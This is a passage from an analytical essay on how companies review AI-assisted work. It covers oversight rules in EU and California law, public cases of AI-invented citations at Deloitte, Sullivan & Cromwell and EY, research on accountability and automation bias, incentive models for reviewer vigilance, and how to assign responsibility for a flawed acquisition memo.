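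Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the agencies stressed that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it. American Banker (2026) reported that it also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

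Banks are not allowed to use these tools unchecked. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised that the general expectations for managing risk still apply, and noted that the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. For now, however, banks have more detailed guidance on independently checking a statistical model that scores loan applications than on checking a chatbot that drafts the memo recommending a loan.

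### What counts as a real review

The most explicit legal tests of human review come from rules on decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or lend to. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A company can avoid this restriction by involving a person, and European data protection authorities have issued guidelines on when that involvement is genuine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. California's rules on automated decisions apply when a company uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement, and they define what counts as human involvement.

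| Rule | What the reviewer must understand | What she must do | What power she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as the guidelines interpret it | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data | Authority to change the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Monitor the system and interpret its output correctly | Ability to disregard or override the output, or stop the system |
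| California | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and any other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision |

The European guidelines exclude token involvement, such as a clerk who routinely applies the software's result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A person at the end of the process is therefore not enough if she nearly always follows the score.

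The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, start to apply in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that use these systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. California's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and companies already using it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

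None of these rules covers a decision to buy a company, but they are useful for judging the manager's review. She has the necessary knowledge and authority, since she understands valuations and can send the memo back. If she approved it after reading only the summary, she would not meet California's requirement to analyse the output and other relevant information. An investigator would struggle to prove this, because an approval without comments doesn't show how long she spent on the memo.

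The tests also concern whether the reviewer can find errors and makes a real attempt to do so. They set no minimum review time or share of errors she must catch. The consultants who followed GPT-4's advice and chose the wrong clothing brand could have met all of California's conditions, since they had access to the interviews and were free to disagree.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

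In several recent cases, errors in AI-assisted work got past a firm's checks and became public. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to examine the computer system behind its automated penalties for welfare recipients. The department paid A$440,000 for a 237-page report, according to The Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The report cited two books that law professor Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and a made-up quotation attributed to a federal judge.

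Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. After finishing the analysis, Deloitte's team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, and had given the tool its complete list of sources. A junior employee with no legal training could have caught the invented books by comparing the finished references with that list, but someone would have had to open the judgment to catch the false quotation.

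In the letter, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology signed by its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if someone looked over the references without following the firm's procedure. A client told only that staff had reviewed the report would not have known whether they had followed that procedure.

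Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. He knew Crawford's field, thought one of the book titles was preposterous, and alerted the press. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the problem from a journalist. In letters it has released, the department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587 because, it said, the report was not of professional quality and Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

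Deloitte repaid that amount, according to Senate testimony reported in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The government still paid about 78 per cent of the price. That may be defensible, because the department kept the report's recommendations and Deloitte insisted that the errors didn't affect them. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and the department published a corrected version of the report in October. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced that version in February 2026, so the review apparently missed something even though it followed a public scandal.

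### The Canadian report

Deloitte's Canadian consulting business had a similar problem with a health staffing plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost almost C$1.6 million. Brake's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four cited papers that did not exist or appeared not to.

The plan cited one of them, a study of rural nurses, to support its claim that paying incentives to keep staff would cost less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, whom the plan named as an author of the study, told Brake that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. A reviewer who searched for the paper would have found the problem, but would then have had to check whether the claim was true without it, which takes longer than correcting a footnote.

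The Independent, a local news outlet, exposed the errors. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and acknowledged using AI for a few citations, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The province had paid for the plan and in March 2026 was still considering whether to seek compensation. Its 2023 contract with Deloitte did not mention AI. Companies bidding for provincial work must now disclose whether and how they intend to use AI, and the province can audit that use.

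A resident also complained to the province's accounting regulator. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, reported that the regulator could not investigate because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company not registered with the regulator, and no member of the registered accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, had taken part. A client may trust a consulting report because of the firm's reputation as an auditor, but an auditor's duties of supervision and review don't apply to the report.

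### A law firm's court filing

Lawyers, however, are responsible for what they file in court. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US bankruptcy court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, and the court can penalise both the lawyer and the firm if the arguments lack one. This rule already covers invented cases, whether a person or an AI tool made them up.

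In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained false citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Opening each cited case before filing would have exposed the false citations. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

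Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm apologised and admitted that it had not followed its own protocols. A second review inside the firm also failed, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (2026). Two rounds of review give little protection if neither reviewer opens the sources, and each may assume that the other has done so. The emergency may have left less time for checking, though the firm attributes the failure to people not following its rules. The opposing side bore at least part of the burden, because its lawyers had to do checking that Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers should have done.

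### A merger study with the wrong totals

The case most like the sensor memo became public in October 2026. The government of Western Australia had paid Deloitte A$166,000 to estimate the cost of merging three universities. Under one scenario, the report listed costs of A$514 million before the merger and A$145 million over the next five years, but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Under another, the total was A$311 million too high. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises an investigation by The Guardian, also mentions invented references.

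A reviewer could have caught the errors in both totals with a calculator. They may have been human errors, since Deloitte disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading, not for calculations. People outside the government found the errors, and the government ordered Deloitte to correct the report, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026). Deloitte maintained that the mistakes didn't affect its modelling or conclusions.

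Western Australia responded more harshly than the federal government. It demanded the whole fee back and suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months, according to *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Deloitte had not yet refunded the fee when the state announced the suspension.

Outsiders also found the errors in a marketing study that the accounting firm EY withdrew in May 2026. GPTZero, which makes software to detect AI writing, had discovered that the study cited a nonexistent McKinsey report, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

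In these cases, academics, journalists, opposing lawyers and other outsiders who could read the documents caught errors that the firms' own reviewers had missed. The cases can't show how often review fails, because errors that reviewers catch internally don't make the news. The sensor memo is confidential, so no outsider would read it before the purchase. The company's own staff wrote it, so there would also be no consultant to ask for a refund.

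## How accountable reviewers should be

Companies hold reviewers accountable partly to get them to check more carefully. Whether this works seems to depend on what reviewers have to explain, to whom, and when they learn that they will have to explain it.

### Whether accountability improves checking

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed up their experiment with a flight simulator and a fallible computer aid by making students accountable for different parts of the task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this benefit. A company that questions its managers only about late memos will therefore probably get memos sooner, but without more careful checking.

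The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automated systems more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the pattern doesn't show that a company can produce careful checking by demanding it. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Extra accountability could also have little effect on a manager who already knows her name will be on the memo.

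In *Check the box!*, people chose job candidates with the help of an AI system. The researchers told one group that they were responsible for the decision and warned another that the system could make errors. In the first task, the responsible group spent an average of 55 seconds on one set of detailed information, compared with 48 for a control group and 74 for the warned group. Each group had only about 30 people, and times varied widely within groups, so the seven-second difference between the responsible and control groups is little evidence that responsibility made people spend longer. The warned group also spent about half as long as the control group on another part of the system, so the warning may have redirected people's attention more than it increased it.

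*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and identified conditions that help to explain such mixed results. Accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if they expect the audience to be well informed, to care about accuracy, to ask how they reached their judgement and to have a legitimate reason for asking. People tend to adopt the audience's opinion when they know it, and to look for reasons why they were right when they have already committed themselves.

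The manager who reviews the sensor memo meets only some of these conditions. She knows before opening the memo that she will have to sign it, but she probably also knows whether the chief executive wants the deal. Once she has approved a first version, she has a reason to defend it.

An audience's wishes can influence even experienced staff. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment with advertising-agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise a similar concern that managers who use advice from algorithms can make worse decisions when they anticipate a third party's preferences. A manager who has to explain her review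 to an enthusiastic chief executive may therefore check less critically than one who explains it to a finance director with no stake in the purchase.

The evidence from language models is more indirect. Payment and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, but participants did not have to justify their answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also treats incentives as a cause of over-reliance on AI. Incentives and accountability overlap, but people can earn a bonus without explaining their reasoning, and the older research suggests that expecting to explain it makes them think harder.

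### Judging the check or the result

A company can judge a manager by how she checked a memo (*process accountability*) or by whether the memo turned out to be right (*outcome accountability*). Outcome accountability is appealing because the committee wants good decisions, which a manager can't produce by filling in a form, but outcomes also depend heavily on luck.

Suppose one in ten memos has a serious flaw, and a careful manager catches 70 per cent of the flawed memos while a careless one catches 20 per cent. If each manager reviewed ten memos, a company that disciplined everyone who missed a flaw would punish about 26 per cent of its careful managers and spare about 43 per cent of its careless ones. In practice it would do worse, because acquisitions also fail for reasons no memo could have predicted.

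*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, then points out blind spots in that research. One plausible weakness of judging the process is that a manager can open every source and record that she has done so without thinking about any of them. The company can make this harder by asking for something she could produce only by checking, such as her own recalculation of the €114 million or the passage in the trade report that supports the growth rate.

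Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, proposes identifying the judgements that a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct if they prove wrong. For the sensor memo, these would probably be the growth rate, the discount rate and the recommendation. This approach doesn't require a complete record of every prompt and revision, which would take too long to read. Ye supports it with cases from academic reviewing and journalism but has not tested it.

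Outcomes are still useful for deciding which reviews to question. If an acquisition fails, the company can ask what the manager checked, what information she was given and what she told the committee. It should also question some reviews of successful purchases, or managers will learn that careless checking matters only when a purchase fails. In a volume on intelligence analysis, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, caution that accountability "is no panacea" and recommend careful field trials before agencies adopt any new form of it. A company could also try a new form of accountability with a few teams first.

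### What it takes to make checking worthwhile

Accountability also works through rewards and punishments. A reviewer who considers only her own interests will check an output if

error probability × catch rate × personal penalty > cost of checking

The personal penalty is what a reviewer would lose if she let an error through, whether money, promotion or reputation. Suppose a proper check takes time and effort she values at $300 and catches 70 per cent of flawed outputs. If 10 per cent of outputs are flawed, the penalty must exceed $300 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7), or about $4,300, to make checking worthwhile for her. The table gives the threshold for other error rates. The last column shows the threshold if the company discovers only half of the errors she misses and traces them to her.

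| Outputs that are flawed | Penalty needed if every missed error reaches her | Penalty needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,300 | $8,600 |
| 5% | $8,600 | $17,100 |
| 1% | $43,000 | $86,000 |
| 0.1% | $430,000 | $860,000 |

As the AI makes fewer errors, the necessary penalty soon exceeds what an employer could reasonably impose. If live formulas and linked sources cut the cost of a check to $100, the necessary penalty would fall to about $1,400 at a 10 per cent error rate and $14,300 at 1 per cent.

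A flat penalty large enough to make a reviewer check everything would waste her time, because she would check routine supplier comparisons as thoroughly as acquisition memos.

Severe penalties fall on careful reviewers too. Suppose a manager properly checks six memos a week for 46 weeks a year and catches 70 per cent of the flawed ones. If 10 per cent of memos are flawed, she still misses about eight a year, and at $4,300 each her penalties average about $35,500. If 1 per cent are flawed, she misses fewer than one a year on average, but each miss costs her $43,000, so the expected total is the same. In that case she has a 56 per cent chance of at least one penalty in any year. Few people would take the job without much higher pay.

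Most employers can't fine their managers. They can withhold a bonus when a manager misses an error, but this makes the problem worse, because the bonus would have to be as large as the penalty it replaces and the company would pay it for every sound memo. On the same figures, the bonuses would cost about $1.1 million a year at a 10 per cent error rate and $11.8 million at 1 per cent. No company would pay this, so employers need another way to motivate their managers.

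Two Wharton professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company may therefore rationally limit its use of advanced AI, accept occasional failures or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. (Wharton's summary carries a note that AI partly generated it and a person edited it.)

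Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result. In their model, AI makes an error with probability p, and a person who puts in effort e catches it with probability q(e). If the company pays R for each correct output, more effort raises her expected pay by R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort. She stops when this equals the extra cost of the effort, c′(e). The company must therefore pay

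R = c′(e) / [p × q′(e)]

which grows tenfold when p falls from 10 to 1 per cent. Cleverer schemes, such as spot checks, comparisons with other reviewers or bonuses for a high overall score, don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay grows without limit under any scheme that rewards only accuracy. But their general proof guarantees much slower growth, and for a person who is neutral about risk the guaranteed minimum only doubles between 10 and 1 per cent.

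Yin and colleagues propose making the AI wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus to reviewers who notice. If a company planted an error in 5 per cent of memos, a bonus of about $8,600 for each one a reviewer caught would justify a $300 check, however rare the AI's own errors were. The bonuses would average $300 a memo, the same as the cost of the check. The researchers tested the scheme on survey and protein data but assumed that reviewers respond rationally to pay, so the tests don't show whether managers would. Planting errors in acquisition memos is also riskier than planting them in routine data, because a missed one might reach the committee.

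Another way to lower the threshold is to tell reviewers where errors are likely. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are flawed, and all the flawed ones are in an identifiable tenth of the total. Then 10 per cent of the outputs in that tenth are flawed, so a penalty of about $4,300 is again enough, and the reviewer can skip the other outputs.

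Field evidence suggests that people put in less effort when AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés, gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations, and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found, in an online fact-checking experiment, that people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. Yet they gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

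A much more accurate tool can more than make up for a less careful reviewer, unless the remaining errors are very costly or the company also produces far more work. These results therefore don't mean that companies should generally buy worse AI.

The arithmetic also leaves out professional pride. A manager who would be ashamed to miss a €10 million error already faces a large personal penalty, and the pilots who felt accountable may have been like this. But pride doesn't make her better at finding errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to use AI and how hard to check its work. Workers who are poor at finding errors gain little from checking, so they may rationally pass the AI's work on unchecked, even when this harms their employer. A worker who finds an error must also redo the task, which makes checking less attractive.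 In this model, changing workers' incentives can help or harm the institution. Training a reviewer who is poor at finding errors may therefore achieve more than threatening her with a larger penalty.

### The person who signs

Suppose the manager receives a 50-page memo on another acquisition at 4.40 p.m., and the committee meets at five. Two analysts drafted the memo with AI and assumed that the target could raise its prices by 4 per cent a year. But the target's largest supply contract, which is in the data room, fixes prices for five years. The manager reads the summary, skims the rest and signs. The company buys the target, and profits fall far short of the forecast.

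If the person who signs is fully accountable, the manager bears the blame. This position has the advantage of clarity. The committee relied on her signature, which would give them no assurance if she could later disown it because she was busy. She could also have refused to sign. Holding one person accountable also discourages people from blaming the machine. Cummings worries in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids may weaken people's sense of responsibility and so erode accountability.

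The objection is that the manager controlled very little. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, just reading 50 pages takes 80 minutes. David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, describes a double bind in which a person keeps responsibility for an outcome without the authority to control it. The manager was in that position if the committee would have gone ahead at five whatever she did.

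Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) helps explain why people may blame her anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed the operators only that the system had signaled a valve to close, not that the valve, which was still open, had closed. The operators still received much of the blame.

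The comparison is imperfect. The operators could not see that the indicator was misleading, but the manager knew she had not read the memo, so she had a choice they lacked. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that an operator is plausibly negligent if they follow an automated system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. The manager could have opened the supply contract, but it was hardly "readily accessible" to someone with 20 minutes, 50 pages and no reason to single out the price assumption.

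She should therefore answer for signing as though she had reviewed the memo, but not for failing to find the contract. Signing that way is a narrower fault than causing the loss, and it was entirely within her control. If she had written that she had read only the summary, the committee could have delayed its decision or knowingly taken the risk.

### The analysts and the executive

The analysts have a stronger duty than the manager to know about the contract, because they chose the price assumption or accepted it from the tool and were best placed to check it. If checking would have cost the analysts $50 of effort and the manager $300, a penalty one-sixth as large would have been enough to make it worthwhile for the analysts, assuming they were as likely to find the error. Holding submitters accountable first also discourages them from producing five scenarios when they can defend only one.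 On this view, the analysts should have had to show where the 4 per cent came from before the memo reached the manager.

However, junior analysts may not know which assumptions need checking. They may also hide their use of AI if admitting it makes them look careless. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used generative AI but were reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might think them lazy or less rigorous. A company that wants analysts to mark the AI's contributions should therefore punish unsupported claims, not disclosure. The manager may also check less if she assumes that the analysts have checked everything because they are held accountable first, as may have happened at Sullivan & Cromwell.

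Neither the analysts nor the manager chose the 20 minutes. Suppose the head of strategy tripled the number of memos and set the deadline, leaving reviewers with far more work than they had time for. Only he could have delayed the meeting, dropped some memos or hired another reviewer, and he also got the credit for faster analysis. If he doesn't answer for the consequences, he has an incentive to keep asking for more memos.

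The executive could reply that he didn't know the review was inadequate. This may be true because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, the errors an institution observes don't show how many more it misses as its checks become less thorough. A reviewer could also blame every miss on lack of time. The executive should be judged by what he knew or could easily have found out. If managers had told him that a memo takes four hours to check and he still allowed 20 minutes, he should answer for most of the loss. If nobody had told him, he should still explain why he never compared the number of memos with the hours available to check them.

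Holding executives accountable for the volume of analysis they commission may lead a cautious one to commission less than the company needs. In this case, a shorter memo or one fewer acquisition under consideration would have been a small loss.

### The firm

Under the remaining position, the firm bears the loss and individuals are held accountable only if they worked carelessly. The firm chose the tool, profits from its speed and can absorb a bad purchase far more easily than any employee. It can also see patterns across hundreds of reviews that no single manager sees. Employees who don't fear punishment for honest mistakes are more likely to report them in time to correct them. In the case of the 50-page memo, the firm would write off the loss and investigate the deadline. It would discipline the manager only for signing without disclosing how little she had checked, and the analysts only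 if they had skipped a required check.

A firm can't explain a decision or change its habits unless particular people do. If only the firm is held accountable, the shareholders pay, and the executive who set the deadline may keep his job. The firm can also use its formal procedure as a defence by pointing out that a manager reviewed the memo.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on either. Zanardelli's *The human-machine paradox* (2025) sees a similar problem in decision-makers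 who treat human oversight as a safe harbour.

Green's argument is about public agencies with power over citizens, and a company that buys another with its own money has more freedom to take risks. But Green's point about evidence still applies. The firm had no reason to believe that a manager could find a false assumption in 50 pages in 20 minutes, so it should not have counted the manager's signature as a safeguard.

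The maker of the AI tool might also share the liability. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) models how to divide liability when a user relies on an AI prediction and harms outsiders. In the model, the manufacturer chooses how accurate the AI is. That choice matters less for the supply contract, because a toolmaker can't know what is in a target's data room unless the analysts give the tool the contract.

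A combination of these positions fits the case better than any one of them. The firm should bear the financial loss from the failed purchase. The executive should answer for the deadline, the analysts for the unsupported price assumption, and the manager for a signature that implied more checking than she had done. When responsibility is divided, everyone may blame someone else, so the company needs to assign each duty before the memo is written.

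### What a reviewer needs before full accountability is fair

Full accountability would mean that the manager answers for any error a competent reviewer would have found, with consequences for her pay or career. This is reasonable only if she had a real chance of finding the error.

She needs enough time to read the memo and test the assumptions that could change the decision. Suppose the 50-page memo takes 80 minutes to read and rests on six such assumptions, each of which takes 20 minutes to trace. The review would then take three hours and 20 minutes, ten times the 20 minutes she had. If the company can't spare that time, it should narrow the task. In 20 minutes she could trace one assumption that the analysts had pointed out, and it would be fair to hold her fully accountable for that one. The company should set the time allowed by how long careful reviews have actually taken, not by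 how long is left before the meeting.

To have adequate access, the manager needs the live spreadsheet, the passages that support the main claims, the data room and an analyst who can answer questions. She also needs to know which parts came from the AI tool and what the analysts told it. If it takes a day to get into the data room, she doesn't have access for a review due this afternoon. She must also know enough about acquisitions to recognise a doubtful assumption, and the company is responsible for choosing someone who does.

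The power to refuse is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper. The manager must be able to send the memo back, postpone it or approve only the parts she has checked, and the committee must respect her decision. She should not lose a bonus because her refusal delayed a deal by a week. If a company has reviewed 500 memos and no manager has ever refused one, either the drafts are remarkably good or managers are not really free to refuse. A senior executive may still overrule her, but he should put his own name to the decision and take responsibility for whatever she had not checked.

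Giving her this power may also improve her checking. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choice may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the person has to make an effort to find out which option is better. When the organisation needs that effort, it is more likely to give the person the authority to decide. Similarly, the manager has little reason to spend three hours on a memo that the committee will approve whatever she finds.

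## Making analysis cheaper to check and keeping people able to check it

The manager who receives 18 memos a week needs four hours to check each one, or 72 hours in total, but she has 40. Her company can narrow the gap within weeks by commissioning fewer memos or making each one quicker to check. It could also train more people to check them, but that takes years.

### Limiting what arrives

A cap on the number of memos is based on the reviewer's hours. If the company wants to keep the manager's utilisation at 0.8, she has 32 hours a week for reviews, enough for eight memos. Someone above the analysts then has to decide which eight of the 18 are worth having. Without a cap, the manager ends up making that decision herself when she chooses which memos to skim.

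*Flow-by-Flow* proposes such a cap for patent offices, journals and other institutions that take submissions from anyone. The cap limits review time, for example to 100 hours a week for a team of examiners, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. The institution sets the limit from its own records, below the workload at which error rates begin to rise.

The paper argues that more accurate AI would not make such limits unnecessary. Suppose a review agency receives 100 applications a year and wrongly approves two. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will wrongly approve three of 300. Harmful approvals will have risen by half, even though each decision is more reliable.

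Whether a company faces the same problem depends on how many memos it acts on. Three times as many supplier comparisons could lead to three times as many contracts, and total losses could rise as they do at the agency. Total gains could rise too, which the argument leaves out. But a company that can afford only one acquisition will still buy one firm after reading memos on three, so a lower error rate should make the purchase safer. The extra memos still add some risk, because a committee that picks the best-looking target will tend to pick one whose memo contains flattering errors, and it is more likely to find such a memo when it has more to choose from.

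If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. A limit on submissions stops their number from growing, but people adapt to limits. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims (the statements that define what a patent protects) in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have been getting longer for two decades. Analysts limited to eight memos could similarly cover three targets in one memo.

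To discourage this, *Flow-by-Flow* scores each submission on features that a program can count:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count, such as pages or assumptions, divided by the usual count for that kind of work, and each w is a weight. With weights of one, a memo with twice the usual pages and twice the usual assumptions scores 4. A memo with twice the pages and half the assumptions scores 2, because a low count cannot offset a high one. Submissions that score above a threshold have to meet an extra requirement. In the paper's example, the submitter has to wait some hours at an office that checks their identity.

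Nobody has yet tested such a score against real review times. In simulations with assumed values, the full scheme postpones overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. It loses this advantage in most simulations if submitters learn to evade the score within about six years.

A company is in an easier position than a patent office, because it decides how many memos to commission and employs the people who write them. It can also require analysts to verify their work before they submit it, which takes up their time more productively than making them wait. Suppose again that the manager spends four hours on each memo, 2.5 of them checking sources and calculations and the rest on judgement. If the two analysts take over that checking, they spend 45 hours a week on it for 18 memos, or 22.5 hours each. The manager can then finish each memo in two hours, including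 half an hour to spot-check the analysts' work.

The person who requests the memo should also book time to check it. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, warns that teams plan around how quickly AI produces a draft, then lose the time they saved to a backlog of checking. The framework has not had a field trial, but this part is simple to apply. A head of strategy who wants a memo by Friday would have to find four free hours in the manager's diary before then.

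### Sorting the work

The manager doesn't need to give every memo the same attention. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) sorts tasks by novelty and verifiability. Novelty is the share of decisions in a task that the AI can't predict from what it already knows, so a person has to tell it what she wants. Verifiability is how far software can check whether the result is correct. The table classifies four business tasks by these two properties.

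| Task | Novelty | Verifiability | Human effort per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a price list into euros | Low | High | 5 |
| Planning deliveries for a new warehouse | High | High | 28 |
| Comparing suppliers each month | Low | Low | 16 |
| Advising on the sensor maker | High | Low | 89 |

Software can check whether a delivery plan keeps lorries within their capacity and drivers within their legal hours, even when the warehouse is unusual, but it can't check whether a supplier will still be dependable next year, even when the company compares suppliers every month.

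The last column comes from a formula in Liang's simulations. With novelty ν and verifiability v, human effort per decision is

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. The table sets "low" at 0.1 and "high" at 0.9. These are invented values, and Liang also chose the constants for illustration, so the numbers show how the model works and not how long the tasks take. Most of the effort in the table goes into telling the AI what to do. If the company counted only the checking, the supplier comparison would need more effort than the delivery plan.

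Liang also argues that better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but that a task twice as large will still need about twice the effort until AI can handle the whole task alone. Liang acknowledges that this proportional relationship follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. It would not hold if the AI learned the person's preferences during the task, or if one instruction settled many smaller decisions. For now it is a reasonable guide to how long the manager needs to judge assumptions, since ten take her roughly twice as long as five.

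The scheme leaves out the stakes and whether the company can reverse the decision, and both can differ even when the analysis is identical. Suppose choosing the wrong supplier costs €2,000 a month. If the company can leave the contract at any time and notices the mistake after two months, it loses €4,000. If it has signed for three years, it loses €72,000. The company could review the supplier comparison more thoroughly before signing a three-year contract. Making the decision easier to reverse is sometimes cheaper, however, and negotiating the right to leave after six months would limit the loss to €12,000.

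McKinsey and Deloitte also recommend sorting decisions. The company should sort them by facts it knows before anyone reads the memo, such as the sum involved and the length of the contract, because sorting by how sound the memo looks would favour fluent drafts.

Different parts of a single memo can also go to different checkers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends sending each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, and having each checker pass on the evidence the next one needs. For the sensor memo, a program could test the sums and an analyst could open the citations. The manager would then receive the assumptions and a record of the findings from both checks. This advice is about software, where automated tests can settle far more questions than they can in a memo.

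### Making each memo easier to check

People may accept wrong answers from AI because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments where people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation of it.

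In easy mazes, people accepted an AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In hard mazes, those with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers, since checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. In the last experiment, they put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

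These results partly explain why earlier experiments so often found that explanations didn't help. In one of those experiments, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as making one's own estimate, so people gained little by checking. Checking a three-page essay on why sensor sales will grow by 3 per cent likewise takes about as much work as making one's own forecast.

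*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether they describe the AI's reasoning faithfully. A highlighted path through a maze lets anyone check whether it crosses a wall. But a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction describes how the AI reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

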